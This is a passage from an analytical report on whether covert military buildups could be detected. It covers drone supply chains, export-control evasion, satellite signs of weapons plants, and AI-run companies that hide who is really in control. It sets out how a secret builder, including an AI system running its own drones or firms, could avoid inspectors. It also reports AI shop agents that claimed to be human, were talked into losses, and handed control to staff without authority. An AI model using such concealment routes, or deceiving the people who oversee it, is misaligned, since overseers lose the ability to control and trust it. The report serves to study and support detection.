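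Russian data point towards the lower figure. The Moscow Times (2025) cites a Russian think tank's finding that drone output in May 2025 was 1.6 times the monthly average for 2024, which would be a rate of about 2.4 million a year. Statement's *Russia’s Drone Industry Surges as Wider War Machine Slows* (2026) cites Bloomberg's estimate that the aircraft sector grew by 68 per cent in 2025, which would imply about 2.5 million drones. Both estimates may rest on the same official statistics, and the second includes manned aircraft.

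Long-range drones are a separate and much smaller category. The foreign intelligence service expected Russia to make 30,000 of them in 2025, including decoys. Katola (2026) reports in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* that Ukrainian military intelligence puts this year's order at over 100,000 drones and calls it a bet on exhausting Ukraine's air defences.

### Commercial parts and military additions

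Most parts of a small drone can be bought on the open market. Militarnyi, a Ukrainian military news site, reports how much of each type of part Ukrainian firms now make or assemble. The table combines its figures with the Snake Island Institute's account of where the rest comes from.

| Part | Do civilians buy it? | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Yes | About 85% made in Ukraine, often from imported carbon fibre |
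| Motors | Yes | Up to 25% made in Ukraine, with imported magnets |
| Flight electronics | Yes | Up to 25% made in Ukraine, with chips from Asia and Europe |
| Batteries | Yes | Packs assembled in Ukraine from imported Asian cells |
| Thermal camera | Yes, though China licenses exports | Up to 25% made in Ukraine, often with Chinese lenses and sensors |
| Radio links | Hobby versions, yes | 50–70% made in Ukraine, with imported chips |
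| Explosive charge | No | Military suppliers |

Vision of Humanity adds that China makes 90 to 98 per cent of the permanent magnets that drone motors and robot joints need. *The Drone Supply Chain War* (Amoah, Bazilian and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at an American university institute, concludes that nearly every drone on both sides contains Chinese materials or components.

The sources of parts for Russian drones have changed during the war. In 2023, 69 per cent of the 174 foreign components that investigators took from three Russian drone models came from American companies, according to B4Ukraine's *2/3 of foreign components in Russian drones are made in the US*. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, reported that by mid-2025 Ukrainian military intelligence was finding more Chinese parts than any others. Frontelligence's open-source investigation, *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing*,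 lists at least 41 Chinese components in the long-range drones that Russia first built with Iranian help.

Ukrainian makers were producing drones in large numbers in under two years. By comparison, Ford took 17 months from breaking ground on a factory to build one bomber. FPV drones came into use in 2023 because artillery shells were scarce, according to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026), and Ukraine made 800,000 drones of all kinds that year. Ukraine's government removed import taxes on drones and parts in mid-2023, and brigades could buy directly from workshops with money from local income tax. A new design could go from concept to combat trial in weeks.

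Drone frames often came from established makers of plastic and aluminium goods, which added them to their existing products. Volunteers assembled drones in improvised home workshops. OSW notes that such scattered production is hard to bomb, but it left the drone forces with more than 250 models of uneven quality. Home workshops would also be hard for an inspector to find, since many have no factory sign or unusual power bill.

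### What export controls changed

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, suspended direct sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022. Ukrainian units turned to intermediaries, and the price of one popular model rose from about $2,600 to $2,900. The suspension did little to reduce supply. In 2023 Ukraine bought 60 per cent of all the Mavic quadcopters DJI made, according to CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power*.

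The Chinese government followed with several rounds of controls. In June 2023 it restricted exports of long-range drones weighing more than 7 kilograms. From September 2023 exporters needed licences for certain engines, infrared cameras and radio equipment, and China forbade the export of any other civilian drone for military purposes, as Egypt Independent reported. That ban depends on the buyer's purpose, which an exporter often cannot know. From September 2024 China restricted exports of motors, frames, flight controllers, radio modules and cameras. It also eased the rules for some consumer models, according to FLYING's *China Restricts Exports of Drones That Could Be Converted for War*.

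These controls raised costs and delayed deliveries. Ukrainian makers said in early 2024 that some parts had tripled in price, and 12 of the 30 firms that the Snake Island Institute surveyed reported delays from China. The Chinese share of Ukraine's imported drone components, by value, fell from nearly 90 per cent in early 2024 to about 38 per cent in the first half of 2025, yet 29 of the 30 firms were still importing from China. OSW found that most foreign drones and parts reach Ukraine through third countries, and that Polish drone exports to Ukraine rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024. Some of the fall in China's share may therefore be due to Chinese goods being recorded as European.

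Russian companies have got around China's controls by buying whole production lines in China and moving them to Russia, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in DroneXL's *China vs. Ukraine* (2026). The head of one Ukrainian drone maker learned of such a purchase when a Chinese factory offered him motors without a wait, because its large Russian customer no longer needed them. Outsiders who track shipments of motors would see Russian imports fall just as Russian capacity rose. Tollast's *Drones* (2025), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London, contrasts China's tighter controls on Ukraine with a growing flow of parts to Russia.

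A toy company might have bought ten thousand ordinary electric motors, but larger quantities could still reveal a drone maker. One Russian company, Rustakt, imported nearly $294 million of Chinese goods between July 2023 and February 2025, including more than $83 million of electric motors, according to Euromaidan Press' *WSJ* (2025), a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. At an illustrative $10 a motor and four motors to a drone, that would supply about two million drones. The newspaper concluded from the scale and mix of the goods that Rustakt both made drones and supplied other makers.

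### Engines labelled as refrigeration units

The best-documented false label was on engines for the Garpiya-A1, a Russian long-range attack drone. Reuters' *Chinese engines, shipped as ‘cooling units’, power Russian drones used in Ukraine* (2025) reports that front companies shipped the Chinese engines to Kupol, a state-owned Russian arms maker, as "industrial refrigeration units". Reuters relied on three European security officials and on contracts, invoices and customs papers, so the evidence doesn't come from a single government's claims.

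According to *Chinese engines for russian drones imported under guise of refrigeration equipment*, Ukranews' summary of the investigation, the maker in Xiamen stopped exporting the engines under its own name after Western sanctions. A shell company in Beijing took over the exports, and two Russian intermediaries passed the engines on to Kupol. The refrigeration label was meant to avoid alerting the Chinese authorities, according to Ukrinform's *China sells drone engines to Russia under guise of refrigerators*.

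The trade grew despite the sanctions. Kupol's contract for 2025 was for more than 6,000 drones, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to the Reuters report in The Japan Times. The company had delivered more than 1,500 by April, which was roughly the pace it needed to fulfil the contract.

A customs officer could not have learned from the declaration that the "cooling units" were aircraft engines, but opening a crate would have revealed it. Without opening one, an analyst could have asked why the importer needed thousands of cooling units and where it had installed them. In an economy that was rapidly building data centres and cold stores, the importer could easily answer those questions. The false label deceived officials who checked one shipment at a time, but people who could compare the shipping papers with the arms maker's own contract discovered it.

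### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones, in an operation it called Spiderweb. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The service had hidden the drones in wooden cabins on ordinary lorries, which drove close to the bases. The cabin roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out. Russian media reported that the drivers did not know what they were carrying.

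Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, including strategic bombers. American officials estimated that up to 20 were hit and about ten of those destroyed. OSW thinks the drones probably relied partly on software that can recognise and follow a target by itself.

Estimates of Ukraine's industrial output would not have warned Russia of this attack. In 2025 Ukraine made more than 450 drones an hour, so the 117 used in the attack were about 15 minutes of output. Zelensky said the operation took about a year and a half to prepare, and the signs during that time were a few rented lorries and some timber cabins. If police had searched one lorry in every thousand at random, they would have had about a 1 in 200 chance of finding any of five lorries carrying the drones. More freight traffic would lower the odds further unless police searched more lorries. Questioning the drivers would not have helped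 if they really knew nothing.

The lorries carried explosives, which a builder of wooden cabins doesn't need, so a search would have found something suspicious. The bases were also few and their locations well known, so Russia could have checked every lorry that parked within drone range of them, which would have been far easier than checking all freight. Defenders with a short list of likely targets can look for weapons nearby without knowing anything about the economy, but this isn't possible when they have to protect every power station and bridge.

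### Ground robots and the first humanoids

Ukraine received nearly 15,000 ground robots in 2025, about three times as many as in 2024, the defence minister said when announcing the FPV figures. The General Staff has since described production of tens of thousands a year. Most of the robots are small tracked or wheeled vehicles. Ukrainian workshops build the bodies, sometimes with steel plating adapted from civilian industry, and import the strongest motors and the more durable radios.

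The robots mostly haul supplies. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, says that robots handle over 60 per cent of logistics transport for the troops, according to *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones*. He did not say whether the figure counts trips or tons, or whether it covers only the last few kilometres to the front. The other common jobs are evacuating the wounded and laying mines. A carrier that takes water to a trench could also take parcels to a farmhouse, so the robots that make up most of the fleet also have the most obvious civilian use.

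In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, dozens of armed Ukrainian ground vehicles cleared mines and fired machine guns at a Russian position while FPV drones attacked from above. Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, report that the Ukrainians took a section of trench without any person crossing the line. Before the attack, drones had dropped loudspeakers behind the Russians that played recordings of Ukrainian voices. People still planned the attack and chose its location.

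Humanoid robots have barely appeared in the war. The American start-up Foundation reportedly sent two of its Phantom machines to Ukraine in early 2026 for trials in reconnaissance and supply, too few to show how useful they are. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) gives average prices as high as $200,000 in 2024 and notes that humanoids are still limited by short battery life and high energy use, and that other kinds of robot are often better at jobs such as moving materials. An army that wanted robots now, including one being built up in secret, would buy tracked carriers instead.

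### The signs that remained military

Parts, workshops and lorries all passed as civilian, and Russia used a former shopping centre. Explosives, military radios and trained drone units were harder to disguise. Syrskyi, citing military intelligence, said that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026 and 7.8 million "combat components", apparently warheads. No civilian industry needs nearly that many small charges. Demand for them grows with the size of a force, so it is good evidence of a buildup but poor evidence of a small raid like Spiderweb.

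Radio links also became more military as the war went on. Jamming neutralised up to 75 per cent of the drones both sides used in 2024, according to OSW, so makers replaced hobby radios with hardened ones. But both armies have also adopted drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, so they need no radio and cannot be jammed. The cable is a telecommunications product, and about 90 per cent of it is Chinese. China sent 328,000 miles of it to Russia and 72 miles to Ukraine, according to a Washington Post report cited by Euromaidan Press. An analyst who waited for military radios would have missed these drones. The analyst would still have noticed the cable orders, unless the country was wiring homes and data centres at the same time.

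Drone pilots need months of practice, and armies have to organise them. Ukraine created more than 60 drone formations from early 2023 and a separate drone branch of its armed forces in June 2024. Russia built elite units around fibre-optic drones. A foreign observer could learn more from such units than from factories, because civilian companies have no reason to form them. Software is making this sign less reliable. Ukrainian designers are developing drones that fly the last few hundred metres themselves, and Vision of Humanity describes a demonstration in which one person controlled more than 200. An AI system that flew its own drones would need neither pilots nor regiments, leaving explosives as the only clear sign of a buildup.

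The war makes detection look easier than it would be in peacetime. Observers knew what Russia and Ukraine wanted drones for, so journalists could treat motor imports as military purchases, and analysts looking at satellite images of the Alabuga plant, where Russia makes long-range drones, knew who its customer was. Leaders on both sides also announced how many drones their countries were making. Someone building up in secret could not publish tenders, whereas Ukraine's 2025 budget openly set aside 775 billion hryvnias, about $18.5 billion, for domestic drones.

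Anyone building up drones for an attack would also have to store them. In the Russia–Ukraine war, designs go out of date quickly as each side finds ways to jam the other's drones, so a two-year-old stockpile might be of little use against a defender who had kept up. Fast, flexible factories reduce that problem because their owner could wait and build the drones in the last few weeks before the attack.

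### Are small drones decisive?

OSW expects drones to remain a complement to conventional weapons. It estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets because of armour and jamming, so destroying one target takes 2.5 to 5 strikes on average. Ukraine still relies on artillery and anti-tank missiles to stop Russian breakthroughs. Conditions at the front also favour drones, because fortifications and minefields along more than 1,200 kilometres force Russian troops to move on foot in small groups, which are vulnerable to drones.

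Drones have caused many casualties and forced both armies to pull tanks and guns back several kilometres from the line. But after both sides had used millions of drones, neither had broken the other, and Russia kept bombing Ukraine after Spiderweb. A builder who wanted to take and hold a country would probably also need armoured vehicles, artillery and air defences, which are much easier to recognise than a quadcopter.

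The failure rates come from fighting between armies that had spent years learning to stop drones. At the Russian bases, where aircraft were parked in the open, more drones got through than would be usual at the front. An opponent that had never faced a mass drone attack would have few jammers and no nets over its roads. It would suffer its worst losses in the first days, before it could copy what Ukraine and Russia have learned, and a surprise attacker would be relying on those early losses.

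## Satellite and document studies of weapons plants

Explosives were the hardest part of a small drone to pass off as civilian. They are also dangerous to make and store, so engineers lay out weapons plants to limit the damage if something explodes. Satellite companies now sell images sharp enough for journalists and research groups to study these layouts.

### What weapons work looks like from above

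Armies that want to launch missiles quickly prefer solid fuel. Lair and Duitsman (2026), in *Saudi Arabia Expands Missile Production At Al-Duwadimi*, compare making a solid-fuel missile to baking a cake. Workers mix dry ingredients with a binder, pour the mixture into a motor casing standing in a pit, and leave it to harden. An accident at one stage could spread to the others, so builders put the stages in separate buildings, divided by concrete walls or banks of earth (berms). Workers store explosives in magazines, often covered with soil.

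Safety rules base the distance between a large explosives store and its neighbours on the weight of explosive inside:

*D* = *k* × *W*^(1/3)

Here *D* is in metres, *W* is in kilograms, and *k* is about 22 in NATO's rule for the nearest houses. A store of 1,000 drone warheads, each with 50 kilograms of explosive, would need about 800 metres of clear ground on every side, or roughly 2 square kilometres. Few industrial estates have that much land to spare. Splitting the stock into ten stores of 100 warheads cuts the distance around each to about 380 metres but uses more land in total.

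Quarry suppliers and firework makers also build berms, so berms are evidence of explosives but not necessarily of weapons. Other features are more specific to missiles. Engineers test a missile motor by clamping it to a stand and firing it. A horizontal stand suggests solid fuel, as CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Suggests Saudi Arabia Is Building Ballistic Missile Factory* noted of a plant found in 2019. Casting solid fuel leaves scraps of propellant, which staff burn in open pits. Arms Control Wonk's *Saudi Arabia Producing Ballistic Missiles*, a blog post, called a burn at the same plant in autumn 2021 the first unambiguous evidence that the plant was operating.

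Analysts can estimate how many missiles a country could build by counting its casting pits. Arms Control Wonk's *Always Be Casting* counts 44 to 56 pits in Iran and assumes that a motor takes six to ten days to harden. With one motor in each pit, Iran could cast enough motors for 136 to 289 missiles in a 31-day month. Most of the uncertainty comes from the hardening time, which photographs can't show. The result is also an estimate of capacity rather than actual production, and similar estimates misled American analysts about Soviet bombers in the 1950s.

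Sometimes the weapons themselves are visible. Militarnyi's *China Increases Production of Launchers for DF-26 Ballistic Missiles* reports that the defence publisher Janes counted 59 missile launchers outside a factory in Beijing.

Guards and fences are weaker evidence, because banks and data centres have them too. Some sites, however, have far more than a business would want. In *Deep in China's mountains, nuclear revival takes shape in remote facilities*, Buckley and Chang describe a double-fenced complex in Sichuan with a 110-metre ventilation stack, where experts believe China makes the plutonium cores of warheads. The complex was already known, since it dates from the 1960s and an American nuclear scientist later visited the area.

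### Chinese missile sites and European arms factories

In November 2025 CNN published a study of 136 Chinese sites linked to missile production or to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. According to Rawabet Center's *‘A new arms race’*, a reprint of the story, CNN's reporters examined public information on China's two largest state-owned defence conglomerates and their subsidiaries, read government notices about building projects, and then looked for the sites in satellite images. One notice mentioned a project in Shaanxi province for the main contractor for solid-fuel rockets, and others gave its size and rough location. CNN used these notices to work out the coordinates, and the images showed blast walls already going up.

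CNN found that 65 of 99 production sites and 22 of 37 Rocket Force bases had expanded since 2020. The sites that grew added more than 2 million square metres of floor space, or about 23,000 each on average. The rate of expansion at the production sites nearly doubled in the two years after Russia invaded Ukraine.

The Financial Times had studied European arms factories by a different method that August. According to the Serbian outlet B92, it used more than 1,000 passes by Sentinel-1, a European radar satellite, to examine 150 sites belonging to 37 makers of ammunition and missiles. Radar works at night and through cloud, and a computer can compare one pass with the next to find disturbed ground. Euromaidan Press, reporting on the FT study, says the area showing changes rose from 790,000 square metres in 2020–21 to 2.8 million in 2024–25, and that about a third of the sites were expanding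 or building.

Both studies started from sites or companies that the reporters already associated with weapons, so they are good evidence that arms production is growing but do little to show that anyone could find an unknown plant. Neither study compared these sites with ordinary factories. That matters little in Europe, where industry has grown slowly and a rise of three and a half times in four years stands out. If the whole economy had doubled every year, construction everywhere would have risen about sixteenfold over the same period, and the arms makers' growth would have looked slow. A study that also measured civilian factories of similar size in the same regions could show whether weapons plants were growing unusually fast, whatever the general rate.

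### The Alabuga drone plant

Russia's plant for long-range attack drones is the best-documented case. It stands in the Alabuga special economic zone, an industrial park near Yelabuga, about 1,100 kilometres from Ukraine. In late 2021 the zone covered about 50 square kilometres and had some 82 facilities, mostly civilian. CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (2026) traces the plant through archived images to two large halls that a builder had begun by March 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine and went to Iran for drones. The halls were complete on the outside by April 2022. Russia then took them over to make the Iranian Shahed-136, which carries a warhead and explodes on its target.

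In February 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that an Iranian delegation had visited an "empty site" in Yelabuga where Russia would build a drone factory. *Is Iran Contributing to Russian Drone Manufacturing in Yelabuga?* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2023) describes a search for the site. All three researchers belong to the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group led by Albright, a former UN weapons inspector. Because the plant was still new, their search is a rough test of whether analysts can recognise a buildup early.

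Albright and his co-authors knew the town, the product and the customer, but they could not say where production would take place. They saw no company in the zone with a mainly military purpose or "significant visible security". Their best lead was Albatross, a maker of survey drones for farms that intended to sell a quarter of its output for military use. It was a sensible lead, and CSIS thinks the drone factory may now also make an Albatross model. But leaked documents later showed that the main company responsible for the Shaheds was the zone's own management company, which Albright's team had mentioned only as a possibility.

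Bad luck hindered the search for the Alabuga drone plant. The satellite picture in the report was ten months old, and a press report of an empty site drew attention away from two finished halls. The picture did show the halls, but they looked like any other warehouses. The White House published their location in June 2023, when the plant was already making drones, according to Iran Watch's *Alabuga Drone Plant*. The public therefore had about four months' warning from the first press report and none from the first confirmed location.

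The distinctive features at Alabuga came later. Russia hung metal netting over the roofs in June and July 2023 and began building a security wall that summer. CSIS dates the wall's completion to September, but *Satellite Imagery Update on Alabuga Shahed-136 Drone Factory* (Albright, Burkhard and Cheng, 2023) still shows a gap in it in late November. A large berm appeared in June 2025 and an earth-covered magazine by September 2025, more than two years after production began. By then an anti-aircraft site stood about a kilometre away; *Alabuga April 2025 Post Attack Analysis and Defensive Site Identification* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2025) located it in images.

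Alabuga is now easy to recognise because netting and anti-aircraft guns protect the plant from Ukrainian attacks. A secret builder in peacetime would face no such attacks and so would not need these defences.

Leaked documents filled many of the gaps in the satellite pictures. The Washington Post obtained internal plans to build 6,000 drones by September 2025 and shared them with Albright's institute, which matched a floor plan to new construction visible in mid-September 2023. Analysts could then tell which activity was under each part of a roof. In a picture dated 27 November 2023, thick snow covered every visible roof except those of the two drone halls, so the halls were probably heated and working. Snow also covered the engine test cells, which suggests they were idle.

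The documents were less useful for judging the pace of production. In August 2023 analysts thought the plant was at least a month behind schedule, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). By April 2024 it had supplied about 4,500 drones, three-quarters of the planned total, with 17 months left before the deadline. Estimates now put output above 5,500 a month, but CSIS warns that imagery alone cannot confirm production rates.

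CSIS counts up to 116 buildings in the Alabuga complex today. Going by its figures for each housing project, up to 93 are dormitories, finished or under construction. A plant run by robots would not need dormitories or fill the car park that Albright and colleagues used as a sign of activity. If fully automated, the complex might have been a couple of dozen warehouses in an industrial park that already had many.

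Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* (2026) reports the zone's expansion between May 2025 and May 2026, although some of the new land may be for other firms. Russia is also building underground workshops there of about 42,000 square metres, slightly more than the area of one of the original halls, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga* (2026). The digging is visible, but snowmelt will not reveal later activity inside the workshops.

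### Finding plants that nobody has listed

Analysts do sometimes find unknown sites. In 2021 two American researchers, Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth, used satellite images from the company Planet to find more than 100 suspected missile silos under construction in China's western desert, according to Anchorage Daily News' *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021). Researchers soon knew of at least three such fields. There are few civilian explanations for more than a hundred similar holes in an empty desert. Even so, the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* (2021) kept to words such as "suspected" and "probable". Lewis thought China might be planning to move a small number of warheads around many silos, in which case counting the silos would not reveal the number of weapons.

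Lewis's team also discovered the Saudi missile plant, and two outside experts agreed that it looked like a place for making and testing rocket engines. Images suggest that construction began in 2013, so the plant went publicly unrecognised for about five years, according to Star Tribune's *Satellite prompt suspicion of Saudi Arabian missile factory*. It stood near a known missile base, a clue that a concealed plant on an industrial estate would lack.

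Analysts may not be watching a site they already know about. Saudi Arabia began clearing ground to extend a missile plant in April 2025, and the extension includes a new casting building at least twice the size of the old one. Lair and Duitsman had followed the plant for years but noticed the work only in September 2026, when wreckage of a Saudi missile in Yemen prompted them to check the country's known missile sites. Most of the construction dates from autumn 2025 onwards, so the delay was about a year.

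CNN's study gives a rough idea of how many sites researchers miss. More than a dozen of the 136 it lists had never appeared in public reporting. If its list were a fair sample of all such sites, earlier researchers would have found at most about 90 per cent of them. The true share is probably lower, because anyone who begins with the same two state conglomerates will miss the same plants, especially those belonging to firms with no known link to missiles.

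A proper test would give analysts a shuffled set of unlabelled pictures of weapons plants and similar civilian factories, and count how many of each they identified correctly. No such test seems to have been published for human analysts or for software, so nobody outside the intelligence agencies can give a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for recognising a weapons plant from above. Agreement among experts about a suspected plant can't replace such a test, because the experts already know what their colleagues suspect.

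The nearest published results are for easier tasks. *Satellite Image Classification with Deep Learning* (2020) describes software that sorts satellite pictures into 63 kinds of object and facility, and *Power Plant Classification from Remote Imaging with Deep Learning* (2021) classifies power stations by type as a trial run for classifying industrial sites. In *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020), 92 per cent of the software's airliner detections were correct. For excavators the figure was 81 per cent, and many of the false detections were ground graders, which look similar. It rose to 91 per cent when the researchers trained the software to recognise graders as a separate class.

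Someone could train software to recognise weapons plants in the same way, but would need many labelled pictures of the civilian factories that most resemble them. Only a few hundred weapons plants are publicly known, and their owners have rarely tried to make them look ordinary. The 92 per cent figure would also fall in a search of a whole country, because so few factories are weapons plants.

### Which features would survive a boom

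The table judges each feature on two separate changes, the growth of civilian industry and the replacement of human staff.

| Feature | Why it separates military from civilian work | Case | Effect of an AI-driven boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide spacing, berms and blast walls | Few civilian firms handle enough explosive to need them | Chinese missile factories | Weakens a little as mining suppliers grow; a plant without staff may also accept closer spacing |
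| Earth-covered magazine | Stores explosives or warheads | Alabuga, 2025 | Survives, but may be far from the assembly plant |
| Casting pits | Only makers of large solid-fuel motors need them | Saudi Arabia, 2025–26 | Survives unless commercial rocket firms multiply |
| Test stands and ranges | Engineers have to fire motors and weapons somewhere | Saudi Arabia, 2019 | Weakens if simulation replaces some tests |
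| Burn pits | Propellant scraps are too dangerous to keep | Saudi Arabia, 2021 | Survives, with less to burn if robots waste less |
| Walls, netting and air defences | The owner expects spies or attack | Alabuga, from 2023 | Fails if owners guard every valuable robot factory |
| Explosives and propellant supply | Civilians do not buy finished warheads | Alabuga's warhead orders | Survives for warheads; weakens for chemicals that mines and space firms also buy |
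| Finished weapons outdoors | A missile launcher has no civilian version | Beijing, 59 launchers | Survives until the owner builds a roof |

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga's Shahed 136 Warheads* (2024) describes slides, from another leak, in which the plant's managers sought far more warheads, and deadlier ones, than Russia had first ordered from Iran. Such a request would look suspicious in any economy, but an outsider would need to see the orders to notice it.

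Space companies are the most likely source of false alarms. A firm that makes solid-fuel boosters for satellites needs casting pits, berms, a test stand and a place to burn scraps, just as a missile maker does. There are few such firms now, and analysts know most of them. If cheap robots and energy led to hundreds of launch companies, the signs in four rows of the table would be much weaker evidence when found together, because one kind of legitimate business would explain them all.

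### Weapons made in ordinary buildings

Missile plants are easy to recognise mainly because of their fuel. Some of the Chinese missile factories that CNN studied are in cities, next to flats and restaurants. One test site in the mountains looked nondescript, and only a university notice revealed who was building it. An owner could keep the propellant work in a remote valley and do the electronics, guidance and machining almost anywhere.

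Drone plants need less specialised construction. Alabuga ran for about two years without a visible magazine, so its warheads must have been stored elsewhere or in an ordinary-looking building. The drones burn petrol, which needs no casting pit, and their frames are mostly carbon fibre or plastic. Armed ground robots would be just as hard to spot, since a tracked carrier becomes a weapon only when someone bolts a machine gun to it.

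A drone force still needs explosives. At 5,500 drones a month and 50 kilograms of explosive each, Alabuga would use about 275 tonnes a month. A new factory making that much military explosive should have the berms and wide spacing described above, even if the drone plant it supplies doesn't. But a state can use an old explosives works whose berms were mapped decades ago, where the only new sign would be more lorries at the gate.

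## Trials and company records: who controls an AI-run firm

An investigator who wondered about extra deliveries to an explosives works would look up the companies that own the works and the lorries, find the people behind them and question them. This method assumes that somebody behind each company knows what it is doing. That may not be true of an AI-run firm, in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions.

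### Owners and order-givers

A corner shopkeeper holds the shares, keeps the profit and decides what to stock. Larger businesses split these roles. The legal owner is whoever the share register names, often another company. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls the business. Managers, who may own none of it, usually give the day-to-day orders.

Suppose a retired dentist, Ruth Hale, puts her savings into Hale Holdings, which owns all of Hale Robotics, a workshop that builds warehouse robots. Some countries, including Britain, require at least one human director, so she pays a services firm to supply one. He is also a director of forty other companies and signs whatever he is sent. An AI system buys the parts, sets the prices, hires the drivers and decides what to build. Every quarter it sends Hale a dividend and a one-page report.

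An investigator now asks why the workshop has bought 20,000 more motors than its robots need. The share register names Hale Holdings and the ownership register names Hale, who has never heard of the motors. The director approved the purchase but can't explain it. The AI system can offer a reason, but no human colleague can confirm it. Nobody has lied on a form, but the investigator still doesn't know what the motors are for.

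Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent called Luna, has a similar structure. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that the shop is a subsidiary of Vendings and Stuff, which is wholly owned by Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems. That minor outlet is the only source here for Vendings and Stuff's place in the ownership chain.

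| | Where an investigator would look | Hale Robotics (invented) | Andon Market (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal owner | Share register | Hale Holdings | Vendings and Stuff |
| Beneficial owner | Ownership register, if there is one | Ruth Hale | Whoever controls Andon Labs |
| Who gives the orders | Contracts, messages, interviews | An AI system | Luna, though Andon Labs staff can overrule it |

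Andon Labs can explain Luna's decisions because its staff are employed to monitor Luna. The main difference at Hale Robotics is that its owner has stopped monitoring the firm.

### What AI managers have done so far

*Project Vend* (2025) describes how the AI developer Anthropic, working with Andon Labs, let its model Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, the shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude lost money, let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

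In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeper a customer database and a web browser, and appointed another AI agent as chief executive. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. The chief executive probably contributed little to this, since it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Making the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price seems to have helped more.

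People still delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and, because Anthropic had withheld access to payments, approved every purchase. During a vote on what to call the AI chief executive, a member of staff persuaded the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had backed one name. The shopkeeper then announced that a human colleague was now the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take control back from him. An ownership register would not have shown these changes in control.

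Andon Market, a shop managed by the AI agent Luna, was a bigger test. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company card. Luna chose the stock, advertised jobs and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off. In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker, in a post quoted by The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Andon Labs said this was, to its knowledge, the first time an AI boss had fired a human. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. But Luna had lost track of its attendance policy until Andon Labs prompted it to search for one, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

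Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson describes such businesses as having no human "decision-makers", Fortune (2026) reported, but staff might disagree. "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation," one employee told the New York Times, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna, the AI boss, had approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop.

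Published accounts disagree about how much money the shop, perhaps the most closely watched AI-run shop in the world, has lost. Entrepreneur puts the loss after four months at $62,000. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* says the balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200, a loss of $38,800. One outlet may have confused the money lost with the money left.

At a café in Stockholm, another of Andon Labs' agents, Mona, filed the forms for food licensing and tax registration itself, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026). It also arranged electricity and internet and got a permit for outdoor tables. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that in under a month Mona spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and took $5,700 in sales. Its purchases included 3,000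 rubber gloves and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs blames the agent's limited memory. An inspector comparing the café's purchases with its stated business would have flagged it, so clumsy AI managers could cause many false alarms.

In September 2026 Andon Labs offered its software, Pion, to other operators through a waiting list, according to the French article *Andon Labs lance Pion*. Andon Labs says the businesses it runs on Pion still lose money. Skyfall AI, another San Francisco start-up, bought three small online businesses and put a network of agents in charge, though a human owner still approves the most important decisions. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, using Skyfall's own figures, that one has more than doubled its monthly revenue, one earns slightly less than when Skyfall bought it, and the third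 is too new to judge.

Buying an existing business, as Skyfall did, would suit someone hiding a buildup better than opening a new shop, because the business already has customers, suppliers and a trading history. When two of Skyfall's agents kept passing a website update back and forth, the system changed its own rules, and it now has a coordinating agent to settle disputes. An investigator's record of who answered to whom, made a month earlier, would have been out of date.

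All these firms are tiny and none of them makes machines. The trials are good evidence that an AI agent can already handle a small company's hiring, buying and official forms. But because the owners were watching closely, the trials provide little evidence of how such a firm would behave under someone like Ruth Hale.

### Companies without human members

Hale Robotics has an inattentive owner, but some legal scholars have asked whether a company could have no owner at all. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way to create one using an American limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. One person forms the LLC and adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides. The person then resigns as the only member. If the company survives without members, the software in effect controls a legal person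 that can own property and sign contracts.

LLC laws usually dissolve a company that has lost its last member, which is an obvious obstacle to ownerless companies. Delaware's law does so unless someone steps in to continue the company. Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement can override this rule. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that legislatures meant such rules to close down abandoned companies, and that courts would not read them as a way to create ownerless ones. Scherer's reading is more natural, but no court seems to have decided the point.

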